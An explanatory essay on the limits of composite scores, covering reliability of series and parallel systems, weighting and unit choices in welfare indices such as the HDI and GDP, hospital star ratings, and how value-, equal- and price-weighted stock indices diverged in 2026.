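# Why Single-Number Scores Fail for Complex Systems

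## What a single-number score is and what it can leave out

A single-number score is a figure that stands for the state or performance of something with many parts. Newspapers rank countries by the Human Development Index, investors follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, and AI companies compare trained models by their average score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Somebody has combined many separate measurements to produce each figure. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) with the European Commission's research centre, cites a review with more than 160 such indices.

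Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to build single-number scores at all. Some hold that a single score can capture something real and that it draws attention from the press and policy makers. Others would stop at a good list of measurements, because the formula for combining them looks arbitrary. The OECD handbook does not take a side. It compares a composite index to a mathematical model, which depends more on the builder's skill than on universal rules and should be judged by whether it suits its purpose. Applying that test requires knowing what is lost when many numbers become one, which a few small examples can show.

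### The terms

A *scalar* is a single number, such as the temperature outside, as opposed to a list of numbers. On a school report, the mark for mathematics is a *component*, one of the measurements that go into a score. The average mark is a *composite score*, a single number computed from several components. A component's *weight* is the factor that sets how much it counts, so mathematics has a weight of two if it counts double. The report itself is a *profile*, the full list of component values before they are combined. *Compensation* happens when a good value on one component offsets a bad value on another, as a high mark in art can make up for a fail in mathematics.

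Two further terms describe the system being measured, not the score. An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one part depends on the state of another. For example, the key to a door's second lock is useful only to someone who can open the first. An *emergent property* is a property of the whole system that depends on how its parts are arranged or interact, and that no part has alone. In *The Material Mind*, a book on the philosophy of mind, Kistler gives the example of a stone arch's stability. If you remove one stone, the arch falls. The weight of a heap of stones is not emergent, because it stays the same however you pile them.

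In *Aggregativity*, a paper in the philosophy of science, Wimsatt (1997) argues that a property can be emergent in this sense and still be completely explained in terms of the parts. An engineer, for example, can explain why the arch stands from the shapes and positions of its stones. Wimsatt looks for the ways in which a whole is not just the sum of its parts. As Kistler sets out the tests, one swaps parts, adds or removes some, rearranges them, and asks whether the property depends on interactions among them. The heap's weight passes every test, but the arch fails when a stone is removed, and failing one test is enough to make a property emergent.

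### Building a composite score

The OECD handbook recommends ten steps for building an index, from a theory of what it should measure to the design of the charts. Three of them produce the number. The builder chooses the components, rescales them, and then weights and combines them in a single step. For example, if someone choosing one of three flats cares about floor area and the length of the commute, those are the components.

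Square metres and minutes cannot be added together, so the next step is to put both on the same scale. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* describes a common method called min-max rescaling, which subtracts the lowest value on the list from each value, divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest values, and multiplies by 100. A shorter commute is better, so the commute scale has to be reversed.

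| Flat | Floor area | Commute | Area, rescaled | Commute, rescaled | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 m² | 15 min | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Middle | 60 m² | 30 min | 50 | 62.5 | 56.25 |
| Large | 80 m² | 55 min | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The middle flat wins. If area gets 70% of the weight, the large flat wins with 70 points, and if the commute gets 70%, the small flat wins, also with 70. Each flat comes first under some reasonable-looking choice of weights. The scores also depend on how the two values are combined. The last column is an ordinary average, which lets a high value fully compensate for a low one, so the small flat's perfect commute makes up for its last place on area. A geometric average (multiply the two values and take the square root) is 0 whenever either value is 0, so the small and large flats drop to 0, while the middle one stays at about 56.

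Rescaling also determines how much of one quantity makes up for a given amount of another. Both ranges in the table span 40 units, so at equal weights one extra square metre makes up for one extra minute of travel. If a fourth flat with 120 m² and a 55-minute commute is added, the range of areas doubles, and it takes two square metres to make up for a minute. The middle flat then falls to 43.75 points, behind the small flat, which still has 50, even though neither flat has changed. To avoid this sort of problem, the European Commission guide tells people who build scores to look out for extreme values, which can become unintended benchmarks.

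Real indices involve the same decisions, and more of them. The Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure that the OECD handbook uses as its running example, has eight components, including patents per head, years of schooling and telephones. It uses the logarithm of the telephone figure, so each additional telephone adds less to the score of a country that already has many. This choice of rescaling formula is also a judgement about development. A component's assigned weight does not by itself determine how much the component affects the final score. The European Commission guide tells builders to check each component's correlation with the final score, and it treats a component as under-represented if that correlation is between −0.3 and 0.3.

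### Three machines

The flats show what a builder has to decide. A single score loses a different kind of information when the parts of a system work together. For example, a factory might have three machines that each work 90% of the time and break down independently of one another.

Suppose two factories each have three machines, and each machine works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The average reliability of the machines is 90% in both factories. In the first, the product must pass through all three machines, so the factory runs only when all of them work, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9% of the time. In the second, any one machine can do the whole job, so the factory stops only when all three fail together. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so the factory runs 99.9% of the time. Over a thousand hours, the first factory loses about 271 hours and the second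 loses about one.

Engineers call these arrangements series and parallel, terms that describe how a failure affects the system, not where the machines stand. Hillier (2021), an operations research textbook, describes systems that work if at least *k* of their *n* parts work. In a series system, *k* equals *n*. In a parallel system, *k* is one, as in a car that can stop on either its front or its rear brakes. Another textbook chapter, *Reliability* (2002), gives an example between these two cases, a space vehicle with three computers that vote on each result, at least two of which must work. If each computer works 90% of the time, the system works 97.2% of the time.

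Using a different average does not close the gap, because the median, geometric average and minimum of three nineties are all ninety. Reporting the full profile does not help either, since both factories have the same scores of 90, 90 and 90. The gap also persists with better machines. In the course notes *OM Calculating Reliability for Parallel and Serial Systems*, parts with reliabilities of 97%, 99% and 98%, an average of 98%, give a system reliability of 94% in series and 99.9994% in parallel.

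These results depend heavily on the machines failing independently. If one power cable feeds all three machines and every stoppage comes from that cable, they stop together, and the factory runs 90% of the time whether it needs one machine or three. *Reliability* makes the same point about the voting computers: if all three run the same faulty program, the vote is no more reliable than a single computer. The list of 90% scores therefore leaves out how the machines are linked and whether they tend to fail together.

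### The argument, and what an objector can say

The example is an instance of a general argument:

1. The score depends on the component values and on nothing else.
2. The property of interest depends on the component values and also on how the parts are arranged or interact.
3. Therefore two systems can have equal scores and differ in that property.

The reasoning is valid, because a formula that receives the same inputs returns the same output. But the conclusion depends on the second premise, which is not true of every system or of every property. It is false of the heap's weight, which can be found by adding up the weights of the stones. The argument therefore doesn't justify distrusting totals in general. Someone has to show, for the system at hand, that arrangement or interaction affects the property in question.

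The objector has a good reply even where the second premise holds. The 72.9% and the 99.9% are themselves single numbers, and they describe the two factories correctly. Reliability engineers calculate such numbers using a *structure function*, a rule that takes the state of every part (1 for working, 0 for failed) and returns 1 if the system works and 0 if it does not. For the line of machines, the rule multiplies the three states together. The expected value of the structure function is the reliability of the system, so the formula accounts for how the parts are arranged. The objector can add that any one stated property that comes in degrees can be reported as a number, even if that number is only the property's measured value. "No single number can describe a complex system" is therefore false if describing means reporting one property.

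I think most engineers would agree that the objection succeeds. It limits the claim to cases where the builder left the interactions out of the formula, as with the average of the three machines, or where the builder included everything but people use the number to answer questions it wasn't built to answer.

A stereo system from *Reliability* illustrates the second situation. The CD player works with a probability of 0.97, the amplifier with 0.99 and each of two speakers with 0.98. If success means sound from both speakers, the system has a reliability of 92.2%. If one speaker is enough, the figure is 96.0%. The two figures differ only because the definition of success changed. The first figure also doesn't determine the second. Suppose another stereo has speakers that never fail and a 92.2% probability that its player and amplifier both work. Its reliability is 92.2% under either definition,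 so it matches the first stereo if both speakers must play but falls almost four percentage points behind if one is enough.

A whole profile could be packed into a single long number by writing its components one after another. But a reader would have to separate the components again before using them, and ranking by the combined number would mean ranking by whichever component came first.

The Stiglitz Commission, a group of economists and social scientists formed at the French president's request to study the limits of gross domestic product (GDP), wrote in 2009 that no single measure can summarise the well-being of a society's members. In a later OECD volume, the chairs of another expert group took the same view of the health of a country, even if one looks only at its economy. These sweeping statements are easier to understand because well-being and health each involve many questions.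 The Stiglitz Commission accepted GDP as a measure of market production but objected to people treating it as a measure of economic well-being.

### Four causes of failure

A score can go wrong for different reasons, and the right fix depends on the reason. The problem with scoring the flats is *arbitrary trade-offs*. The formula has to set how many minutes a square metre is worth, but no fact about the buildings determines that rate. Publishing the profile solves this because each reader can then apply their own rate.

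*Hidden variation* can make even a score with one component misleading, because that component may already be an average over people, places or times. The Stiglitz Commission points out that if inequality grows fast enough, most people can become worse off while average income rises. Suppose five households each earn 20,000. If four of them fall to 18,000 and the fifth rises to 38,000, the average rises by 10% to 22,000. To see that most households lost income, the reader needs the spread of incomes, which a longer list of averages would not show.

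A score that credits each part with a fixed contribution cannot account for *interactions between parts*. In the line of machines, repairing one machine adds nothing while another is broken, but adds a whole day's production once the other is running. A builder who has measured how the parts affect one another can include those effects in the formula, as the structure function does.

The last cause is *properties that only the whole system has*. The factory that needs just one of its machines keeps running when any one of them breaks down, and no single machine has that capacity. Interactions often produce such properties, so the two causes overlap, but the remedy is different. Somebody has to observe or model the entire system, because there is no component to attach a weight to. More than one of the four causes can affect the same score.

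A score matters more when it decides what is kept and what is discarded, and such a score is often called *fitness*. Biologists use the word for an organism's success at surviving and reproducing. Programmers in evolutionary computing, who let candidate designs vary and compete, borrowed it for the number their software uses to select which designs to copy. In a 2006 article, Wimsatt remarks that even in biology people slip into treating fitness as a property of the organism, when it is a relation between the organism and its environment.

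## How welfare indices add unlike things

A person choosing a flat can decide privately how many minutes of travel a square metre is worth. When the United Nations ranks countries by health, schooling and income, its statisticians make similar trade-offs for everyone who reads the ranking. Most readers never notice because the published formula lists weights and doesn't state the trade-offs, but anyone can calculate them from the formula.

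### From weights to prices

Most composite scores are weighted sums. The builder multiplies each component by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the first component falls by one point, the score drops by w₁. Each extra point on the second component adds w₂, so the second component must rise by w₁/w₂ points to make up the loss. If health has a weight of 0.6 and income a weight of 0.2, three points of income make up for one point of health.

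Munda and Nardo's *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (2005), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derives the rate at which one component compensates for another in other formulas too. The rate equals the effect on the score of a small change in the first component, divided by the effect of an equally small change in the second. In a weighted sum both effects are constant, so the rate is the same for a healthy country as for one in the middle of an epidemic. Compensation also has no limit, so in a sustainability index of this type, enough economic growth makes up for any amount of environmental destruction.

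A weight in such a sum therefore sets how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. Builders usually treat it as a measure of importance, and a 2003 OECD document that Munda and Nardo quote advised them to give more weight to the more significant components. But the weights also depend on the units of measurement. Suppose an index combines GDP with the percentage of species under protection, and its builder decides that €100 million of GDP makes up for one percentage point of protected species. The weight on species must then be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If the builder switches to GDP per head in a country of a million people, the same trade is €100 a head, so the ratio drops to 100. The weight on GDP has grown a millionfold relative to the weight on species, although the builder's view of how much GDP matters hasn't changed.

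Munda and Nardo recommend starting with trade-offs, by finding two options that people consider equally good and calculating the weights from them. For example, someone who would be equally happy with a 60 m² home and a 30-minute commute or a 70 m² home and a 50-minute commute values 10 m² as much as 20 minutes, so a square metre needs twice the weight of a minute. An index with *n* components needs *n* − 1 such comparisons. This is much harder than asking people what is important, which is probably why few index builders do it.

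Munda (2012), in *Beyond GDP*, points out that a weighted sum also requires its components to be *preferentially independent*, meaning that people's preferences over some components must not depend on the levels of the others. Index builders rarely test this assumption, and it can easily fail. For example, how much income a town would give up for a cleaner river may depend on whether it has another source of drinking water. If the amount does depend on that, no fixed set of weights can represent the town's preferences.

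### Weights and influence

A component's weight also doesn't determine how much it affects the final scores. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) measured the gap between weight and influence in six published indices. They defined a component's influence as the share of the variation in the final scores that would disappear, on average, if one held that component fixed.

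A university dean might score staff by giving equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated and publication scores have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total score, and teaching and administration for 11% each. The dean could rescale the scores so that all three vary equally. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each then accounts for 66% of the variance, and publications for only 23%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because teaching and administration account for some of the same variance.

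The Human Development Index (HDI) of 2009 had four components, and Paruolo and his colleagues had complete data for 142 countries:

| Component | Weight | Influence on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| School enrolment | 11% | 81% |
| GDP per head | 33% | 84% |

Enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence. Countries where people live long also tend to be richer and better schooled, so each component ranks them in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues conclude that in such cases the weights are little more than cosmetic.

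A component's influence on an index can differ greatly from its assigned weight. The Sustainable Society Index gave "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World" the same weight, two sevenths, but their influences were 64% and 6%, because some of the index's components tend to fall when others rise. In a 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had half the weight of academics' opinions but only about a quarter of the influence.

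Paruolo and his colleagues also looked for weights that would give each component the influence the index's builders had announced. For the Sustainable Society Index, they found a solution with only positive weights, in which the two components would need 16% and 41%. For the other four indices they tried, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a country would lose points by improving on that component.

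Munda and Nardo think someone building an index who wants weights to express importance should not add up its components. They recommend rules in the tradition of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician who studied voting. The simplest version compares two countries at a time and ranks higher the country that does better on the components with more total weight. The size of each lead doesn't count, so a huge lead on one component cannot compensate for narrow defeats on all the others.

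Comparing years by whether most pollutants rose or fell can produce circular rankings. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives an example with three pollutants, whose readings are (2, 6, 3) in the first year, (4, 4, 4) in the second and (1, 5, 5) in the third. Two of the three pollutants rise from the first year to the second, and two rise from the second to the third, so by majority pollution increases each year. Yet two of the three are lower in the third year than in the first, so by the same rule pollution has fallen over the whole period.

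### Changing the units

Anyone who builds an index by adding its components has to adjust the weights whenever the unit of a component, such as GDP per head, changes. Often nobody knows the right adjustment, because the weights came from an opinion poll or are all equal. The choice of unit can then decide the ranking. Suppose inspectors score two sites by averaging the readings for two pollutants, so that a higher score means more pollution. If they later report the first pollutant in milligrams instead of grams, its readings become 1,000 times larger, which can reverse the ranking of the sites.

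| | Site A | Site B | More polluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original readings** | 2 and 50 | 4 and 40 | |
| Arithmetic mean | 26 | 22 | A |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 12.6 | B |
| **Readings with the smaller unit** | 2,000 and 50 | 4,000 and 40 | |
| Arithmetic mean | 1,025 | 2,020 | B |
| Geometric mean | 316 | 400 | B |

Changing the unit reverses the ranking of the two sites under the arithmetic mean, even though the air and water at both are unchanged. Under the geometric mean, the new unit multiplies both scores by the square root of 1,000, so the ranking stays the same.

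Welsch finds the same reversal in Dutch data. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average of the two figures fell from 258 to 255. Environmental scientists can express phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which is ten times as much. In that unit, the average rose from 1,635 to 1,650.

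Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which formulas are safe from this problem. The central result, which Welsch restates, applies under these conditions:

1. Every component is a positive number on a *ratio scale*, where zero means none of the thing and only the size of the unit is a matter of choice, as with kilograms.
2. People may change the unit of each component independently of the others.
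3. No such change may alter the ranking.
4. The ranking is continuous, so tiny changes in the readings cannot make it jump.
5. Raising any one component, with the rest fixed, always moves a site in the same direction in the ranking.

Only weighted geometric means, which raise each component to a fixed positive power and multiply the results, satisfy all five. The reason is easiest to see with logarithms. Changing a component's unit multiplies its values by a constant, which adds a constant to its logarithm at every site. If no such shift can affect the ranking, the trade-off between any two logarithms must be the same everywhere, so the ranking must follow a weighted sum of the logarithms. That sum is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean.

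The result guarantees a consistent ranking, but that ranking can still be wrong. With equal weights, the geometric mean treats doubling one pollutant as just as bad as doubling the other, which a toxicologist might know to be false. When the pollutants' relative harm is known, a weighted sum is better. For example, a kiloton of phosphorus feeds unwanted plant growth in water about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so one can add the two with phosphorus weighted ten times as heavily, and convert the weights if the units change.

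On some other scales, the zero point is arbitrary as well as the unit. Water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C, and the ratio changes in Fahrenheit. If people can choose the unit and zero of each component independently, the only continuous rankings that don't depend on those choices are those that use one component and ignore the rest. Welsch notes that some water quality indices combine temperature with amounts of pollutants, and that no formula can do this without its rankings depending on the choice of scale.

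### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the HDI since 1990. Until 2009 it was a weighted arithmetic mean. The 2010 edition combined three components, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with a geometric mean:

HDI = (life expectancy × education × income)^(1/3)

The education component combines average years of schooling with the years a child can expect to spend in school. Income enters as a logarithm, so an extra dollar counts for less in a richer country.

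UNDP switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean so that high scores on some dimensions would compensate less for low scores on others. Under an arithmetic mean, a country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70, the same as a country with 0.7 on everything. Under a geometric mean, the uneven country gets only 0.62. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, list this penalty and greater robustness to rescaling among the method's advantages.

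The HDI has only part of that robustness. UNDP rescales each component using a minimum and a maximum. Changing the maximum multiplies every country's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but changing the minimum alters the ratios between countries and may change the ranking.

The new formula also changed how much extra income makes up for a lost year of life. With an equally weighted geometric mean, offsetting a one-point drop in the life expectancy score takes a rise in the income score equal to the income score divided by the life expectancy score. An extra point therefore raises the index most when it is added to a country's lowest-scoring component. In the poorest countries that component is usually income, so a one-point gain in income makes up for a loss of more than one point in life expectancy.

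Round numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose the income scale runs from $150 to $100,000 a head and the life expectancy scale from 20 to 85 years. For an income *y* and a life expectancy *L*, the income that makes up for one year is, for small changes:

- arithmetic mean: *y* × ln(100,000/150) / (85 − 20)
- geometric mean: *y* × ln(*y*/150) / (*L* − 20)

| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
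| Income per head | $200 | $40,000 |
| Life expectancy | 50 years | 80 years |
| Value of a year, arithmetic mean | $20 | $4,000 |
| Value of a year, geometric mean | $1.92 | $3,720 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a year of life is already worth 200 times as much in the rich country, because its value is set at 10% of income everywhere. Switching to the geometric mean barely changes that value in the rich country but cuts it by 90% in the poor one.

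In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra annual income per person would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in the HDI. For Zimbabwe, then the poorest country on the list, the figure was $0.51, less than 0.3% of average income. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would therefore raise the country's HDI. The figure was $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 for the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, while the richest country's income was 460 times the poorest's. Switching to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

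By contrast, the new index values an extra year of school at many times the year's economic return, according to *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the published version of Ravallion's critique.

Francisco Rodríguez defended the HDI for UNDP, arguing that monetary values of life and schooling are irrelevant to the index and that it is incorrect even to calculate them. He also defended the geometric mean because it ended the assumption that income can fully replace health. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that these positions are inconsistent, because how far one component can replace another is a matter of trade-offs. He agreed that the old formula was flawed, but said UNDP could have fixed it with a less troublesome formula by the economist Satya Chakravarty.

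Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agrees that Chakravarty's formulas have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but finds that the HDI gives more sensible rankings. Zambrano traces the problems with the HDI's trade-offs and Chakravarty's rankings to particular assumptions behind each method, and shows how to build an index without those assumptions.

Other defenders make a more modest case for composite indices. El Kotob (2025), in *Pointing the way*, an article for UNDP, compares an index to a passer-by in Abu Dhabi who points a driver towards Dubai. The passer-by's arm is a few degrees off, but the driver still takes the right road. Alkire, in *Measures of Human Development*, says that institutions publish indices to attract policy makers' attention and expose poor performance, and that a table of trade-offs would do neither very well.

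The data partly support this defence. In the analysis by Paruolo and his colleagues, the 2010 HDI was the best balanced of the six indices, with influences of 84%, 87% and 90% for its three equally weighted components. When components rise and fall together this closely, almost any reasonable formula will put Norway far above Niger. The trade-offs matter when components move in opposite directions within one country. In Ravallion's example, a poor country's health system collapses while its economy grows slightly. The country's HDI could rise, wrongly indicating that conditions there had improved.

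### GDP and market prices

GDP is also a weighted sum, but its weights are prices, so statisticians don't have to invent them. Suppose an economy produces 100 loaves of bread at €2 and 10 haircuts at €20, for a total of €400. Ten extra loaves make up for one lost haircut because customers pay ten times as much for a haircut. The choice of units doesn't affect the total, because prices change with the units. If statisticians count bread by the dozen, the price becomes €24 a dozen and the total is still €400.

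Market prices justify adding bread and haircuts together when the aim is to measure market output. Munda argues that a common yardstick makes sense only for a single objective. Calories are enough to compare meals if someone only wants to eat fewer of them, but not if they also care about taste and cost. Similarly, money works as a yardstick for economic efficiency, but it is inadequate when health or the environment matters for its own sake.

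Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that one can scarcely infer a nation's welfare from them, as the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* recalls. The UN Secretary-General made a similar case in remarks the Daily Tribune published as *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026). GDP includes the proceeds of deforestation and overfishing but leaves out unpaid activities that sustain life. In effect, it gives zero weight to those activities and to the fish left in the sea. The Secretary-General added that a given amount of income counts the same whether it goes to billionaires or to the poor, which is a case of hidden variation.

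Pricing everything the market leaves out would require judgements, like the weights in the HDI. An economist can assign a price to a forest's beauty, but that price would not be based on actual sales.

### Publishing the list

The Stiglitz Commission preferred a list of measurements to a new composite index. In a passage that Paruolo and his colleagues quote, the commission wrote that people who build composite indices often publish their weights but seldom spell out or justify the value judgements behind them. It recommended considering eight dimensions of well-being together: material living standards, health, education, personal activities such as work, political voice, social connections, the environment and insecurity.

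In May 2026 a UN expert group took up this approach in its report, *Counting What Counts*, which proposes a *dashboard*, a set of indicators that people read side by side. Rajendran (2026) reports in *Beyond GDP* that the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig chaired the group and that its 31 indicators are meant to complement GDP. According to The Tribune's *UN panel urges countries to move beyond GDP*, the indicators cover present well-being, inequality and the resources a country keeps for the future, including natural and social capital. The group wants governments to build their own versions of the dashboard and use them in budgeting.

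A dashboard avoids arbitrary weights by leaving its indicators uncombined. But it can't be used to rank two countries except in the rare case where one is at least as good on every indicator. A finance minister who reads all 31 indicators still has to divide a budget between clinics and schools, and that division implies weights for health and education even if nobody writes them down. Munda observes that there is no accepted method for combining such indicators into something as immediately useful to policy makers as GDP.

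Munda doubts that there is a correct overall verdict on a country, because "good" depends on a purpose in a way that "old" does not. An old car is an old means of transport, but a good car may be a bad means of transport in a medieval city centre. Similarly, a country can have good incomes and a bad environment, and on this view there need not be any further fact about how good it is overall. People can still choose rationally between countries, but they have to say what they are choosing for.

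### Hospital ratings

Patients choosing a hospital for an operation may not want to study dozens of measurements. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, therefore combine many quality measures into a rating of one to five stars. Few hospitals are good at everything, so changing the weights given to these measures can move a hospital to almost any rank.

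The weights in hospital scores have also implied odd trade-offs. An American index of patient safety originally gave pressure ulcers 21 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery, because its builders weighted incidents by how common they were and ignored how much harm each one did. NHS England left the questions in its patient experience score unweighted because it had no sound evidence for any weighting, but this gave the questions equal weights, for which the evidence was no better.

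A score can still treat unlike outcomes as equal even if it doesn't let good results make up for bad ones. One proposed measure for colon cancer surgery gives a patient 1 if everything goes well and 0 if anything goes wrong, so a patient who stays in hospital too long gets the same 0 as a patient who dies.

Missing measurements can change the weights without anyone deciding to. The American star ratings average whichever measures a hospital has, so each remaining measure counts for more when others are missing. Specialist hospitals report fewer measures than general hospitals, and in 2015, 87% of them received four or five stars, compared with 28% of all hospitals. Some of them may provide better care, but the ratings don't show how much of the gap comes from better care and how much from reporting fewer measures.

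## What a stock index reports and what it hides

The components of a stock index are all share prices in the same currency, so its compilers don't have to compare unlike things, the way hospital raters have to compare an infection with a long wait. They still have to choose weights, and on some days the index would rise under one set of weights and fall under another.

### Three ways to weight the same shares

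A stock index tracks the combined price of a chosen set of shares. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers 30 large American companies, is *price-weighted*, an old method that adds up the price of one share in each company. The S&P 500 is *value-weighted*, so each company counts in proportion to its market value, which is the share price times the number of shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at 7,746 as Dow Outpaces Nasdaq* (2026) points out that banks therefore count for far more in the Dow than in the S&P 500.

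An *equal-weighted* index puts the same amount of money into every company. The S&P 500 has an equal-weighted version with the same members, each making up about 0.2% of the total. TradingCenter.it's *S&P 500 in calo, indice a pesi uguali in rialzo* explains that the weights drift as prices move and that the compilers reset them every quarter.

Three invented firms show how far the methods can diverge in one day:

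| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value at the start | $800 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Share price at the start | $20 | $100 | $80 |
| Return on the day | +10% | −10% | −10% |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted index | from 1,000 to 880 + 90 + 90 = 1,060 | +6% |
| Equal-weighted index | (10 − 10 − 10) / 3 | −3.3% |
| Price-weighted index | from 200 to 22 + 90 + 72 = 184 | −8% |
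| Median stock | the middle one of the three returns | −10% |

All four figures are correct. Together, the investors who own the three firms gained 6%. Someone who put the same sum into each firm lost 3.3%, and someone who bought one share of each lost 8%. The typical firm lost 10% of its value.

The price-weighted figure is the hardest to defend, because the size of a share is arbitrary. If Firm A merges every ten of its shares into one, its share price rises to $200 but the firm's value stays the same. With the same returns that day, the sum of the prices now goes from $380 to $382, so the price-weighted index gains 0.5% instead of losing 8%. The merger only changes the unit, as when inspectors switch from grams to milligrams of a pollutant. The other three figures stay the same.

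Value weighting has no such flaw, but it allows a great deal of compensation. Sohn (2026), in *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker*, gives the example of a $3 trillion company whose shares fall by 10%. Ten companies worth $30 billion each would have to double in value to offset the loss.

### A record index with most of its members below their peaks

The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 on 6 October 2026, according to the Associated Press figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/6/2026* (2026). Hindustan Times' *In 2000, the S&P 500 crashed 49%* (2026) dates the record close to 5 October, but the index gained 45 points on 6 October, so it must have closed lower the day before, at about 7,774. NDTV Profit (2026) gives the right day but puts the peak at 7,844.52. That is almost certainly the index's high during trading, since Khaleej Times' *S&P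 500, Nasdaq hit record highs as Treasury yields stall, oil slips* (2026) has it at 7,840.66 late that morning.

A week later the index was still within 0.2% of its record close, at 7,805.45, as Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/13/2026* (2026) reported. On the same day, 84% of its 503 components stood at least 10% below their own record highs, according to a count by the investment site The Motley Fool that Hindustan Times cites. (There are 503 because three companies have two classes of shares.) The Kobeissi Letter, a market newsletter, made a similar count when the index was about 2% below its peak, and NDTV Profit published the results:

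| Fall from the stock's own peak | Share of S&P 500 stocks |
|---|---|
| At least 10% | 84% |
| At least 20% | 59% |
| More than 30% | 41% |
| More than 50% | 17% |

The headline of International Business Times' *The S&P 500 Is Up More Than 10% This Year* (2026) gives the share of stocks down 20% as nearly 40%, not 59%. The figures probably differ because one measures declines from all-time highs and the other from the highs of the past year.

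These counts don't prove that a few giants were holding up the index, because companies reach their peaks at different times and part of the gap would exist under any weighting. Suppose an investor puts $100 into each of three firms. The first holding climbs to $120 and slips back to $105. The second then climbs to $125 and slips to $110, and finally the third climbs to $140. The total is now $355, higher than ever, though two of the three holdings are 12% or more below their peaks. To judge whether 84% is unusual, one needs to know the figure at earlier records.

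There is some evidence that it was unusual. On 2 October, as the index approached its record, 75% of its stocks were trading below their average price of the previous 50 days. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 nears an all-time high* (2026) reproduces a post in which Eric Balchunas, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called such records historically rare but increasingly normal. On the day of the record, only 24 stocks reached their highest price of the year, according to Marketplace's *The stock market gap between AI and everything else is growing* (2026). Yet by late morning that day, rising shares on the New York Stock Exchange outnumbered falling ones by almost three to one.

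A Reuters analysis of 12 October measured every stock from the start of the year, which avoids the problem of staggered peaks. According to the summary in ARIVA.de's *Rekord-Illusion?* (2026), the index had gained about 14% since January, while more than 200 of its stocks, over four in ten, had lost value. More than half had therefore kept their value or risen, which is a milder picture than the 84% suggests. But an investor who knew only the 14% could not have known that so many stocks had fallen.

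### When the giants fall

Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft made up more than 21% of the S&P 500, compared with 13.4% for IBM, AT&T and ExxonMobil at their height in the mid-1980s, according to Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record*. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 companies with a stake in artificial intelligence, including eight utilities, and found that they accounted for 48.68% of the index's market value. In the equal-weighted version, which gives every company the same weight, they make up about 8%. If all 41 fell by 10% and the other stocks didn't move, the standard index would lose 4.9% and the equal-weighted one 0.8%.

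People often describe value weighting as flattering the market, because the giants hide the weakness of everyone else. In 2026 it did the opposite for much of the year:

| Period | S&P 500 | Equal-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| January to late July | +8.5% | over +13% |
| 2 June to late July | −2.4% | nearly +4% |
| January to 28 August, with dividends | +13% | over +16% |
| 22 October | −1.21% | +0.77% |
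| The whole of October | about −1% | +4.8% |

The July figures come from *Wavering Magnificent Seven set to test depth of Wall Street’s bull run* (Krauskopf, 2026), which reported that about two-thirds of the members had risen since early June even though the index had fallen. The August figures come from Kiplinger's *There's a 750% Reason You Should Check Which S&P 500 ETF* (2026). The smaller companies fell behind between August and the October record. An analyst quoted by Marketplace said the change began when the Federal Reserve chairman signalled higher interest rates in August, which hurt homebuilders and other firms that depend on borrowing.

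Then the largest companies' shares fell. In October the equal-weighted S&P 500 beat the standard index by 5.7 percentage points, its widest monthly margin since April 2009, according to a Kobeissi post cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026). On 5 November the standard index was down 3.2% by late morning and Nvidia was down 8.3%, but The Korea Times' *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026) reported that about two in five stocks in the index were rising.

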